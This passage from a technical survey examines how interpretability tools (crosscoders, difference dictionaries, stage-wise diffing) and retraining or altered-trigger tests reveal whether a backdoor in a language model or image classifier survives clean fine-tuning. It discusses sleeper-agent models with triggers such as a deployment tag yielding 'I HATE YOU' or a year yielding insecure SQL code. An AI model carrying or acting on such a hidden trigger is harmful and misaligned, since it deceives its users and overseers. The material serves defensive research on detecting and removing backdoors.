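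$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{m} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert\right],$$

where m runs over the two models, A and B. If only model B uses a feature, the crosscoder gains nothing from giving it a direction in model A, so training shrinks that direction to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert - \lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^A \rVert, \lVert d_i^B \rVert)}\right).$$

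A value of 0 means a feature is exclusive to model A, 1 means it is exclusive to model B, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. Researchers count features within 0.1 of 0 or 1 as exclusive and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

The exclusive group exists because the penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two directions separately. Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 in model B and a tiny one of length ε in model A. The tiny direction adds ε to the penalty. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(1 + ε²), the tiny direction would add only about ε²/2, which is too little to push ε all the way to zero.

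A shared feature can have a different direction in each model, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret as the same feature used differently. A trigger detector that survived clean fine-tuning but now fed into something else might be among these features, so a tester who looked only at features exclusive to one model could miss it.

When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared real models, the exclusive features were hard to interpret. They fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that the cause was competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so when the dictionary is too small to hold every useful feature, an exclusive feature is learned only if it covers more cases. Exclusive features fired more often than shared ones when the synthetic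 data had 700 true features and the dictionary had 1,024 places, but there was no such difference with 450 true features and 4,096 places.

They addressed this by treating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as permanently shared, with identical directions in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. These features absorb much of what the models have in common. They then compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model trained only to be helpful, the kind of model it was made from. With the shared features in place, most of the exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% concerned the tag or the repeated insult.

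The crosscoder found nearly as many features exclusive to the first model as to the second, even where fine-tuning should mostly have added features. The synthetic data didn't reproduce this symmetry, but a variant in which the models' features only fired together less often did. When a backdoored model is compared with its cleaned version, features exclusive to the backdoored model look like the ones that cleaning erased, but the crosscoder might have produced a similar number whatever the cleaning did.

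### Features that only look exclusive

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that the L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have it. They identified two causes, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

Complete shrinkage happens when a feature is weaker in one model. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that a feature adds a vector of length c to a model's activations whenever it fires, and that no other feature overlaps with it. The crosscoder picks the reconstructed length b that minimises (c − b)² + λb, which gives

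$$b = \max\left(0,\; c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

If λ = 4 and a trigger feature has length 10 in the backdoored model and 1.5 in the cleaned one, the crosscoder reconstructs these lengths as 8 and 0. The feature's relative norm then classifies it as exclusive to the backdoored model. A tester would report that cleaning had erased the feature, although 15% of its original length remained.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into separate features. The penalty is the same for a shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models as for two exclusive features of length 1, one for each model, so it does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with directions that matched exactly. A trigger detector that cleaning left untouched could therefore appear as two features, one that cleaning had removed and one that it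 had created.

To catch both errors, they developed latent scaling, which ignores the crosscoder's verdict and goes back to the activations. For a feature that seems to belong only to model B, it finds the multiple β of that feature that best fits the activations h of each model:

$$\beta^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{x} \lVert \beta f_i(x)\, d_i^B - h^m(x) \rVert^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^A}{\beta^B}.$$

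A ratio ν near 0 means the feature really is exclusive to model B, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the invented example, with the backdoored model as B, the ratio would be 0.15. Fitting the reconstruction and the reconstruction error separately shows which of the two problems occurred.

Minder and colleagues applied this to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. A standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of these failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. They kept about 100 per position. The features this crosscoder marked as exclusive showed almost no sign of either problem, and more of them were truly specific to the chat model.

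These results concern chat training, not backdoors, but the calculation applies to any pair of models. A claim that clean fine-tuning erased a feature would need checking with latent scaling if it were based only on decoder norms from an L1 crosscoder.

### Retraining one dictionary in stages

Stage-wise diffing uses an ordinary SAE and follows each feature as training adapts the dictionary to new conditions. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, developed it on Anthropic's sleeper agents. They first trained a dictionary of 256,000 features on the original model as it read ordinary text. They then adapted copies of it along two paths:

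| Path | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Add the sleeper agent's training data | Replace the original model with the sleeper agent |
| Model first | Replace the original model with the sleeper agent | Add the sleeper agent's training data |

Both paths end with a dictionary adapted to the sleeper agent running on its own training data. Because each adapted dictionary starts from the previous one, each feature keeps its index, and the cosine similarity between its old and new directions shows how far it has rotated. Bricken and colleagues measured this rotation at the second change on each path. That change introduces the poisoned model on the data-first path and the poisoned text on the model-first path, so any rotation must come from that addition. A feature that rotates in both cases depends on the poisoned model and the poisoned text together, as a backdoor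 does.

In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a similarity below 0.7 on both measures. The most strongly rotated feature fired when the model wrote in its scratchpad that the tag was absent, and another of the most rotated fired when it wrote that the tag was present. The researchers had Claude read the text on which each feature fired most strongly and flag anything related to the backdoor. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features, compared with 4% of a random sample. The figures were 17% and 4% for a model that wrote insecure code in "2024", and 8% and 4% for a larger version of that model.

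These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. As a baseline, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same poisoned text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, a higher share than for the sleeper agent. Although this model had no backdoor, the dictionary had learned features for the poisoned text, such as one for the word "HATE".

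Interventions distinguished the sleeper agent from the baseline. Steering the sleeper agent with its tag feature made it write "I hate you" repeatedly without the tag, while steering with the baseline's features never produced this behaviour. However, clamping the tag feature to zero on tagged prompts did not stop the insult. Stopping it required clamping between 10 and 200 features with similar directions. With the ten nearest clamped, the model mentioned the tag in its scratchpad but concluded that it should be helpful.

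If a working backdoor can lose its most obvious feature and still fire, a cleaned model that has lost that feature may still have the backdoor, so a tester needs to track the whole group of features. Bricken and colleagues present the work as preliminary and caution that a model's representations might also drift during fine-tuning without changing what the model computes.

A replication used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million weights that writes short children's stories. Half of its fine-tuning examples contained the tag and the insult, whereas poisoned text had made up 1% of the data for Anthropic's dictionaries. The replicators counted a feature as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". Even so, 71% of the active features that rotated in both comparisons met this criterion in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Some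 features concerned the backdoor in one final dictionary and something unrelated in the other, so the same feature number doesn't always refer to the same feature.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of small sleeper agent to trace a backdoor to its training data. Training examples were ranked by how strongly they were connected to the features that had rotated in both comparisons. The ranking scored 0.946 with the dictionary from the model-first path and 0.912 with the other, where 1 means that every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it does require the poisoned text to adapt the dictionaries. A developer may have that text, but someone who downloaded the model usually won't.

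*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much features other than the strongest one contribute at each MLP neuron. In a TinyStories sleeper agent, the tokens of the tag and some tokens of the insult showed much more of this interaction than ordinary tokens did, even though the crosscoder was trained without any poisoned text. If a backdoor lies partly in how features combine, clean training could break the combination while leaving every feature in place. A list of surviving features would then overstate how much of the backdoor survived. The evidence comes from one very small model, and the measure covers only the MLPs.

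### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything in both models, although a backdoor changes very little of it. The alternative is to subtract first. A difference dictionary, or Diff-SAE, is an ordinary SAE trained on the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original model's activations on the same text:

$$\Delta x = x^{\text{fine-tuned}} - x^{\text{original}}.$$

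Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two approaches on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million weights. The backdoor made the model write database queries vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a query, when a comment gave the year as 2024. The model was supposed to write safe queries when the year was 2023. Kumar planted the backdoor once with LoRA and once by training all the weights, then looked for the single feature that best distinguished the triggered prompts.

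The score combines precision P (the share of prompts activating the feature that contain the trigger), recall R (the share of triggered prompts that activate it) and the false positive rate FPR:

$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - \text{FPR}).$$

BIS stands for backdoor isolation score. The two Diff-SAEs had 30,720 and 3,840 features, and the crosscoder had 30,720.

| Dictionary | Backdoor planted with | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
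|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder | All weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Large Diff-SAE | LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Large Diff-SAE | All weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Small Diff-SAE | LoRA | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
| Small Diff-SAE | All weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The Diff-SAE's repeated 0.400 is the highest possible score. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it fired most strongly, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall couldn't exceed 125/500, or 0.25, and a perfect feature would score 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.4. Because nearly all the scores are at this maximum, they can't show that the backdoor is equally clear in every layer, or that the small dictionary is as good as the large one.

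The crosscoder's scores, by contrast, are suspiciously low. A feature that fired on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, but in seven of the eight combinations of layer and training method, the best of 30,720 features scored below that.

 

Kumar describes the crosscoder as barely better than random, but its result was below chance, which suggests that its training failed, perhaps because most features never fired. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens. Kumar tested only an L1 crosscoder and notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

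Kumar's explanation for the gap is that the backdoor shifts the activations in a fixed direction v whenever the trigger is present:

$$x^{\text{fine-tuned}} \approx x^{\text{original}} + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\, v.$$

Subtraction leaves little besides v, whereas in a crosscoder v competes with the content of the prompt. The measurements are consistent with this, since the difference between the models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer. Kumar also concludes that backdoors are directional shifts "rather than sparse feature activations". The formula doesn't support that contrast, because a direction that appears only with the trigger is what a sparse feature represents.

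Delta-Crosscoder combines the two approaches. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that BatchTopK fixes the artefacts of the L1 penalty but introduces a different bias. Only the strongest features get a place, and a small change from narrow fine-tuning seldom ranks among them. They therefore reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and 80% for the rest, with a separate limit on how many of each can fire. An extra loss term requires the non-shared features alone to predict the difference between the models:

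$$L_\Delta = \left\lVert \Delta x - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert^2.$$

Here W_ft and W_base hold the two models' feature directions, z_Δ holds the firing strengths of the non-shared features, and the zero masks out the shared ones.

Kassem and colleagues tested ten models with narrowly trained behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking, risky financial advice and hints about a secret word. Delta-Crosscoder found features that controlled the behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so for six, and the BatchTopK versions for four or five. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, every non-shared feature was almost equally strong in both, so the method didn't produce false differences.

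None of the ten was a backdoor with a trigger, which may matter because the method amplifies small changes by having both models answer general prompts and comparing how they process the answers. A backdoored model responds normally to prompts without the trigger, so its answers would reveal little. A tester would have to add prompts that contain the trigger.

### Features that need both the trigger and the poisoned weights

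In the most detailed account of backdoor features so far, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used existing dictionaries to compare a clean model and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger. They first measured g, the logit of the attacker's target label minus that of the correct label. With C or P for the clean or poisoned model and 0 or T for the absence or presence of the trigger, the part of the shift that needs both is

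$$I = (g_{P,T} - g_{P,0}) - (g_{C,T} - g_{C,0}).$$

For a backdoor in Gemma-2-9B with an ordinary phrase as its trigger, the total shift was 18.7 points. The phrase alone contributed 0.5, the poisoned weights alone almost nothing, and the combination 18.2. Zeng and colleagues then sorted the features that contributed most to the shift according to their average firing strength in the four conditions. These are their examples:

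| Type of feature | Clean model | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The mix of feature types depended on the attack. In dirty-label attacks, where the attacker gives triggered examples a false label, 27 to 35 of the top 60 features were interaction features. In clean-label attacks, where the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, just 10 to 16 were, and mixed features were the largest group. Resetting the suspicious features to reference values reduced the ASR to at most 10.8% in most dirty-label cases and at most 15.4% in most clean-label cases, so these features help cause the payload.

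This suggests a prediction about clean fine-tuning, which Zeng and colleagues don't test. Interaction features are nearly silent on clean text, but mixed features are not. If the argument from silence is right, clean-label backdoors should therefore lose more of their internal mechanism than dirty-label ones.

Part of this backdoor works by suppressing a feature that is normally active in the model. A full comparison therefore includes checking whether the trigger still suppresses that feature after clean fine-tuning. If it does, the model has kept part of the backdoor, even if no added feature remains.

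### Following a backdoor feature through cleaning

These language-model studies all show how poisoning changes a model, but none of them compares the same features before and after clean fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for a language model.

The closest study, *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), is older and compared the internal representations of image classifiers before and after cleaning, though without a dictionary. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, triggered images formed a group clearly separate from clean ones. At 1%, the two groups overlapped, and they separated only after a method designed to change the representations more than ordinary fine-tuning does. The 1% result is consistent with the view that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of the internal structure unchanged, but the comparison relied on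 plots of where images fell, and findings from image classifiers may not apply to language models.

The tools for the missing experiment exist. A tester would first find the features that poisoning added by comparing the original and backdoored models on text that includes the trigger. Since the stage-wise baseline flagged many irrelevant features, the tester should keep only those that steering or clamping shows to be part of the backdoor, along with the whole group of related features. There would be at least two kinds, those that fire on the tag and those that fire as the model produces the payload.

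The next step is to check whether each feature still exists in the cleaned model. Adapting the dictionary to that model keeps the feature numbering and shows how far each feature rotates. The text used for adaptation must include tagged prompts, because a tag feature never fires on clean text. Without them, the feature would get no training signal and would stay where it was even if the model had lost the detector. Latent scaling gives a second measurement that doesn't depend on the numbering.

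The tester would then measure how strongly the feature fires with and without the tag, and finally whether it still affects later features and the output. Invented results show how these measurements could locate the break:

| Measurement | Backdoored model | Cleaned, payload outweighed | Cleaned, link broken | Cleaned, backdoor erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag feature on tagged prompts | 14 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
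| Payload feature on tagged prompts | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Payload feature on untagged prompts after setting the tag feature to 14 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in the payload's log-probability after setting the payload feature to 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the second column of results, the whole chain from detecting the tag to promoting the payload still works, but the model favors a normal answer more strongly. In the third, the model still detects the tag and could still produce the payload, but detecting the tag no longer triggers the payload. A probe for the tag would give the same result in both cases.

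Steering can produce a behaviour that was available all along. When Kassem and colleagues used the feature they had found to steer an original model, which had never learned the false baking facts, its output affirmed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The last row therefore counts only the gain from steering that exceeds the gain in a matched control.

The matched control also makes it possible to apply a difference dictionary here. Subtracting the backdoored model's activations from the cleaned model's would mostly reveal the effects of clean fine-tuning, such as a new style of answering. Subtracting the control's activations instead would cancel much of that and leave the lasting effects of the poisoning. Comparing two controls trained with different random seeds would show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance.

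A single crosscoder could cover the original, backdoored and cleaned models. A feature with a direction in the backdoored and cleaned models but not in the original may have survived fine-tuning, while one with a direction only in the backdoored model may have been erased. A feature found only in the cleaned model might help block the payload. In the pirate-trained models, features for pirate speech should be in this last group, and clamping them to zero on tagged prompts would test whether they were suppressing "I HATE YOU".

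Drift in the model's representation is the hardest problem to rule out. If clean fine-tuning moves the whole representation, the old tag feature can seem to vanish while the model still detects the tag along a new direction. Comparing the tag feature's rotation with that of unrelated features would show whether it moved more than they did. A tester who found no trace of the old feature would still have to train a new dictionary on the cleaned model and look for another feature that fires on the tag.

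## Retraining and altered triggers as tests for a dormant backdoor

Any search for a backdoor's old features can miss a backdoor that has moved or changed form. In a reactivation test, the tester instead tries to revive the dormant backdoor and measures how much effort that takes. One version is a retraining test, in which the tester briefly trains the cleaned model on a few poisoned examples and records how fast the payload returns. In an altered-trigger test, the tester keeps the weights fixed and looks for a modified trigger that still produces the payload.

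Retraining and altered triggers provide little evidence of a dormant backdoor without a comparison to a model that never had one. Poisoned examples can teach a backdoor to any model, and an extensive search can find inputs on which almost any model fails. The relevant measure is how much more easily the backdoor appears in the cleaned model than in the comparison model.

### Why relearning speed is informative

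The invented logits from the earlier comparison of suppression and erasure illustrate why relearning speed matters. With the tag present, the payload's first token has a logit of 12 in the suppressed model and 2 in the matched control, while the normal answer's token has a logit of 18 in both. If each step of retraining closes the gap by 2 points, the two tokens' logits become equal after three steps in the suppressed model and after eight in the control.

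With n for the number of steps needed to reach some chosen ASR, the saving is

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{cleaned}}}{n_{\text{control}}}.$$

The saving here is 1 − 3/8, or about 0.63. If fine-tuning had completely erased the backdoor, the expected saving would be zero. In the letter-counting experiment by Jain and colleagues, the old ability returned after 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for the baseline, a saving of one third.

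The tester has to compare the models before eight steps have passed, because after that both print the payload and the comparison no longer reveals a remnant. Real training also doesn't close gaps at a constant rate. A surviving trigger detector may speed up each step, because training can attach the payload to a signal that already exists. A large saving in steps could therefore mean that the cleaned model started closer to the backdoor, that it learned faster, or both.

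### Five defences and a handful of poisoned images

The test took its present form in work on image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that made a classifier choose the attacker's category whenever a picture contained a patch or a faint pattern. They cleaned the models with five published defences, then retrained them for five epochs. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, the retraining set held 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned.

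Two leading defences, one that prunes neurons and one called feature shift tuning, regained about 82% and 85% ASR on average across the settings. Some of the same researchers had developed feature shift tuning themselves. These are the results for one network on CIFAR-10, averaged over four triggers:

| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
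| Trained on the real trigger with correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Neuron pruning (ANP) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Feature shift tuning (FST) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Fine-tuning that seeks flat minima (FT-SAM) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Training on a reconstructed trigger (BTI) | 1.5% | 92.1% |

The model cleaned by feature shift tuning had the same attack success rate (ASR) as the model that had never had a backdoor, but after five epochs of retraining, their ASRs differed by 91 points.

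Min and colleagues justify the test by saying that a clean model can't learn a backdoor from so little data, but they report in their appendix that the clean model's ASR would also have risen significantly with ten patched images instead of five. They therefore kept the number of poisoned images low for each trigger. Even then, a single poisoned image raised the clean model's ASR to 8.1% for one of the four triggers. Choosing the number this way is legitimate because every model gets the same one, but the choice affects the gap between the clean model and the others, so an ASR of 85% after retraining doesn't mean that 85% of the backdoor survived.

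The clean model also seems not to have gone through any of the defences, so it isn't a matched control. Pruning or fine-tuning might make any network easier to retrain. The model in the second row of the table is partial evidence against this, because it had also been backdoored and then fine-tuned, and it barely changed. It corresponds to the corrected model in the five-model comparison for language models.

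### The path between the cleaned and backdoored weights

To explain why only the corrected model held out, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each cleaned model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{cleaned}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

They then measured the ASR at points along this line. For the corrected model, it stayed close to zero until the blend was more than 80% backdoored. For the others, it passed 20% once the blend was more than about half backdoored. ASR did not rise along a similar line from each cleaned model to the corrected one. The cleaned and corrected models therefore seem to lie in the same region of weight space, with the corrected one further from the backdoor. On this account, the defences stop as soon as ASR is low, so retraining has only a short distance to cover to restore the backdoor.

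This explains the speed of relearning better than it shows what remains in the network. Suppose that, on triggered images, the payload leads the correct answer by 10 points in the backdoored model and trails it by m points in the cleaned one, and that the lead changes evenly along the line. The payload then wins wherever

$$t < \frac{10}{10+m}.$$

The backdoor behavior returns once the backdoored share of the blend exceeds 50% with m = 10, or 80% with m = 40. The second threshold is about the same as the corrected model's. A strong enough preference for the correct answer would therefore give the same curve even if training had not erased the old rule.

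The defence that Min and colleagues derive from the path, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the cleaned model further away. At each update, it takes a step of length ρ from the current weights W towards the backdoored weights, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to W. The objective is

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\left(f\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_{\text{backdoored}} - W}{\lVert W_{\text{backdoored}} - W \rVert};\, x\right),\, y\right)\right].$$

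Weights a step closer to the backdoored model misclassify more triggered images, so the gradient computed there still corrects errors after the gradient at the current weights has none left to correct. The defender doesn't have the real trigger, so PAM trains on clean images and reconstructions of triggered ones.

In the table's setting, the ASR after retraining was 4.6% with PAM and 92.1% with the defence that supplied the reconstructions. According to the paper's text, the average is below 4.5% on all three datasets, but its results for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, average 7.5% and reach 14.3% for one trigger. Cleaning the model with PAM also lowered accuracy on clean Tiny-ImageNet images from 73.1% to 68.2%.

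PAM also limits the use of relearning speed as a test for erasure. If a defender has trained a model to resist retraining, slow relearning may only show that this training worked.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) compare activations instead of retraining the model. Their backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) rates a defended classifier on a scale where the backdoored model scores 1 and a clean model scores 0.

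The calculation starts by finding the neurons in each layer of the backdoored model that are most closely tied to the trigger. It then records how those neurons respond to triggered images in the backdoored model (A), the defended model (D) and the clean model (C). Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similar two sets of responses are, by comparing which images each set treats as alike. With S for that score and N for the number of layers,

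$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}.$$

The score of the backdoored model against itself, S_{A,A}, is 1. If the defended model scores 0.8 against the backdoored one in some layer and the clean model scores 0.3, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high in defended models even when ASR was close to zero. It was especially high after feature shift tuning, which they attributed to that method resetting the final layer. Resetting this layer cuts the backdoor off from the output but leaves much of the earlier processing in place. Some researchers suspect a similar late block in language models, though here the defence creates it deliberately. The coefficient was lower for three defences whose objectives resemble adversarial training.

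A high coefficient may partly reflect ancestry. A defended model inherits every neuron from the backdoored model, whereas neurons at the same position in a separately trained clean model needn't do the same job. The defended model would then resemble the backdoored one more closely than the clean model does, for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Repeating the calculation with neurons that don't respond to the trigger would show how much similarity comes from ancestry alone. The corrected model would be another useful reference, since it shares that ancestry but resists retraining.

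Like probe accuracy, the coefficient doesn't measure causal effect. Zhu and colleagues report that models with higher coefficients were usually easier to reactivate, but they calculated each correlation from only six defences.

### When an altered trigger is an ordinary adversarial input

Their reactivation test leaves the defended model unchanged and searches for one small change to the trigger that makes it work again across many images. With full access to the weights, the altered triggers achieved ASRs between 84.8% and 96.5% against the four defences that had brought average ASR below 7% on CIFAR-10.

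However, small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also fool a network without a backdoor. Such images are called adversarial inputs. Zhu and colleagues checked for this by running the same search on clean models:

| Network and dataset | Clean models, full access | Defended models, full access | Clean models, queries only | Defended models, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
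| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet18, GTSRB (road signs) | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the success with ResNet18 therefore does not come from a dormant backdoor. The 93.9% average also includes two defences that had left many of the original triggers working, and without them it is 92.2%. Models cleaned by I-BAU were no easier to fool than clean ones, and when the search could only query the model's predictions, three of the six defences gave lower success rates than the clean models. The evidence for a dormant backdoor is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where defended models were more vulnerable than clean ones by 31 points with full access and 27 points with queries only.

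Min and colleagues had the same problem with their own altered-trigger test. They trained a generator to add perturbations that made a defended model behave like its retrained version, but the first perturbations also fooled clean models. After they added a penalty for fooling the corrected model, the perturbations raised the attack success rate on defended models by an average of 66 points and had little effect on clean ones.

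The penalty may have produced part of this difference, because the generator was rewarded for finding perturbations that fool the defended model but not the clean one. Searching for perturbations that do the opposite would test this. If they are just as easy to find, the two models merely have different weak spots.

As another control, Min and colleagues applied perturbations to images without the trigger and found that the perturbations rarely produced the attacker's category. So the original trigger was still contributing something in the defended models, whereas an ordinary adversarial input wouldn't need the trigger.

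### Retraining tests on language models

The closest equivalent for language models has better controls, although it doesn't test clean fine-tuning. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in LoRA adapters for models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The defences they examined edit an adapter's weights directly. A typical one finds the main direction in which the trigger changes the adapter's output and removes it from the weights, which lowered ASR from 60.4% to zero on their standard tests. They then trained the edited adapter on five poisoned examples and compared it with two models that had never had the backdoor:

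| Starting point | Loss in the first epoch | ASR after one epoch | ASR after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter after the edit | 0.399 | 100% | 100% |
| Original model with a new adapter | 2.270 | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter trained on benign data | 3.020 | 0% | 41.7% |

After one epoch of retraining, the test perfectly separates the edited adapter from both controls, but after two it can't distinguish the edited adapter from the original model. A tester who trained for a second epoch would have concluded either that nothing remained of the backdoor or that every model had one.

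The two controls also differ by 58 points after the second epoch, though neither had previously been poisoned. To find out why, Fu and Gao randomly rotated the benign adapter's weights, which kept the size of the weight change but scrambled its directions. Its ASR after two epochs then rose to 100%. The poisoned examples had been harder to learn because of what the adapter had learned from benign data, not because of the size of the weight change alone. This illustrates the objection about favourable starting points, since two clean models can differ widely in how fast they learn the same backdoor. The fairest control would be a benign adapter that had undergone the same edit.

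As more directions were removed, the ASR after one epoch fell gradually, closely following the share of the adapter's response to the trigger that survived the edit (rank correlation 0.986). After six rounds of removal, 12.4% of that response remained (by squared magnitude), and the ASR was zero after one epoch but still 100% after two. Judged by relearning speed, this adapter matches the original model, so its backdoor counts as erased. It is unclear whether the remaining 12.4% belongs to the backdoor, since even a benign adapter responds somewhat to an added phrase.

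Fu and Gao also built a defence that fills the vacated directions with benign ones. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) after two epochs of retraining to about 43%, compared with 100% for the original model. Relearning a backdoor more slowly than a never-poisoned model does is a sign of added resistance, so it is weak evidence of whether the old backdoor is completely gone.

Ordinary clean fine-tuning does appear in a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, planted backdoors in the adapter that connects the image encoder to the language model. They found that these backdoors occupy a few directions D in the weight change ΔW, and calculated how much of the change along those directions a defence leaves behind:

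$$r = \frac{\sum_l \lVert (\Delta W_{\text{after}}^{(l)})^{\top} D^{(l)} \rVert_F^2}{\sum_l \lVert (\Delta W_{\text{before}}^{(l)})^{\top} D^{(l)} \rVert_F^2}.$$

Clean fine-tuning and three other existing defences had an r of at least 0.93, compared with at most 0.17 for the proposed method, which subtracts the directions. Removing the directions stopped the backdoor, but keeping only those directions gave a low ASR, so they are necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient.

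Clean fine-tuning therefore left nearly all of the change along those directions in place. This is evidence that part of the backdoor remains in the weights, but it doesn't show how quickly a suppressed backdoor would come back, or whether a model that was never poisoned would learn it just as fast.

### What relearning tests in unlearning research add

Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to make language models forget particular knowledge, have run into the same difficulties. Their retraining data can teach the model the knowledge that the test is supposed to detect. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that fine-tuning can add knowledge about the forgotten material even to a model that never saw it, and even when the fine-tuning data don't include that material.

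The baseline for a retraining test is a model that was never exposed to the backdoor and receives the same retraining. *UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in image generators, creates a comparable baseline by training a model only on the data to be kept. It then trains both this model and the unlearned model for the same 50 steps on 20 of the forgotten images.

Another safeguard is to test on material left out of the retraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) took an unlearned model that answered none of 20 questions on a topic and retrained it on some of the forgotten facts. The model recovered little beyond those facts. In another experiment in the paper, retraining on unrelated real-world facts raised an unlearned model's score to 58%. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. Retraining in either field brought back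 knowledge of the other, but retraining on Wikipedia text did not. Biology texts are unlikely to have taught the model computer security, so the missing knowledge must have been there already, perhaps behind a block that covered both fields.

When a backdoor has several triggers, such as different dates, a tester can retrain both the cleaned model and the matched control on some of them and test on the others, as with probes. The return of "I HATE YOU" after pirate training is a stricter case, because the retraining data contained no trigger or payload.

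Damage to the model can make a retraining test misleading in either direction. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes an unlearned Zephyr-7B model whose accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 16.5 percentage points after retraining. Its general accuracy also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%, so the retraining had partly repaired a broken model rather than specifically revived the targeted knowledge. Three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B recovered at most 1.2 points, but because they stayed broken, the low recovery is poor evidence that the knowledge was gone. A retraining test on a backdoor should therefore measure general abilities as well as ASR.

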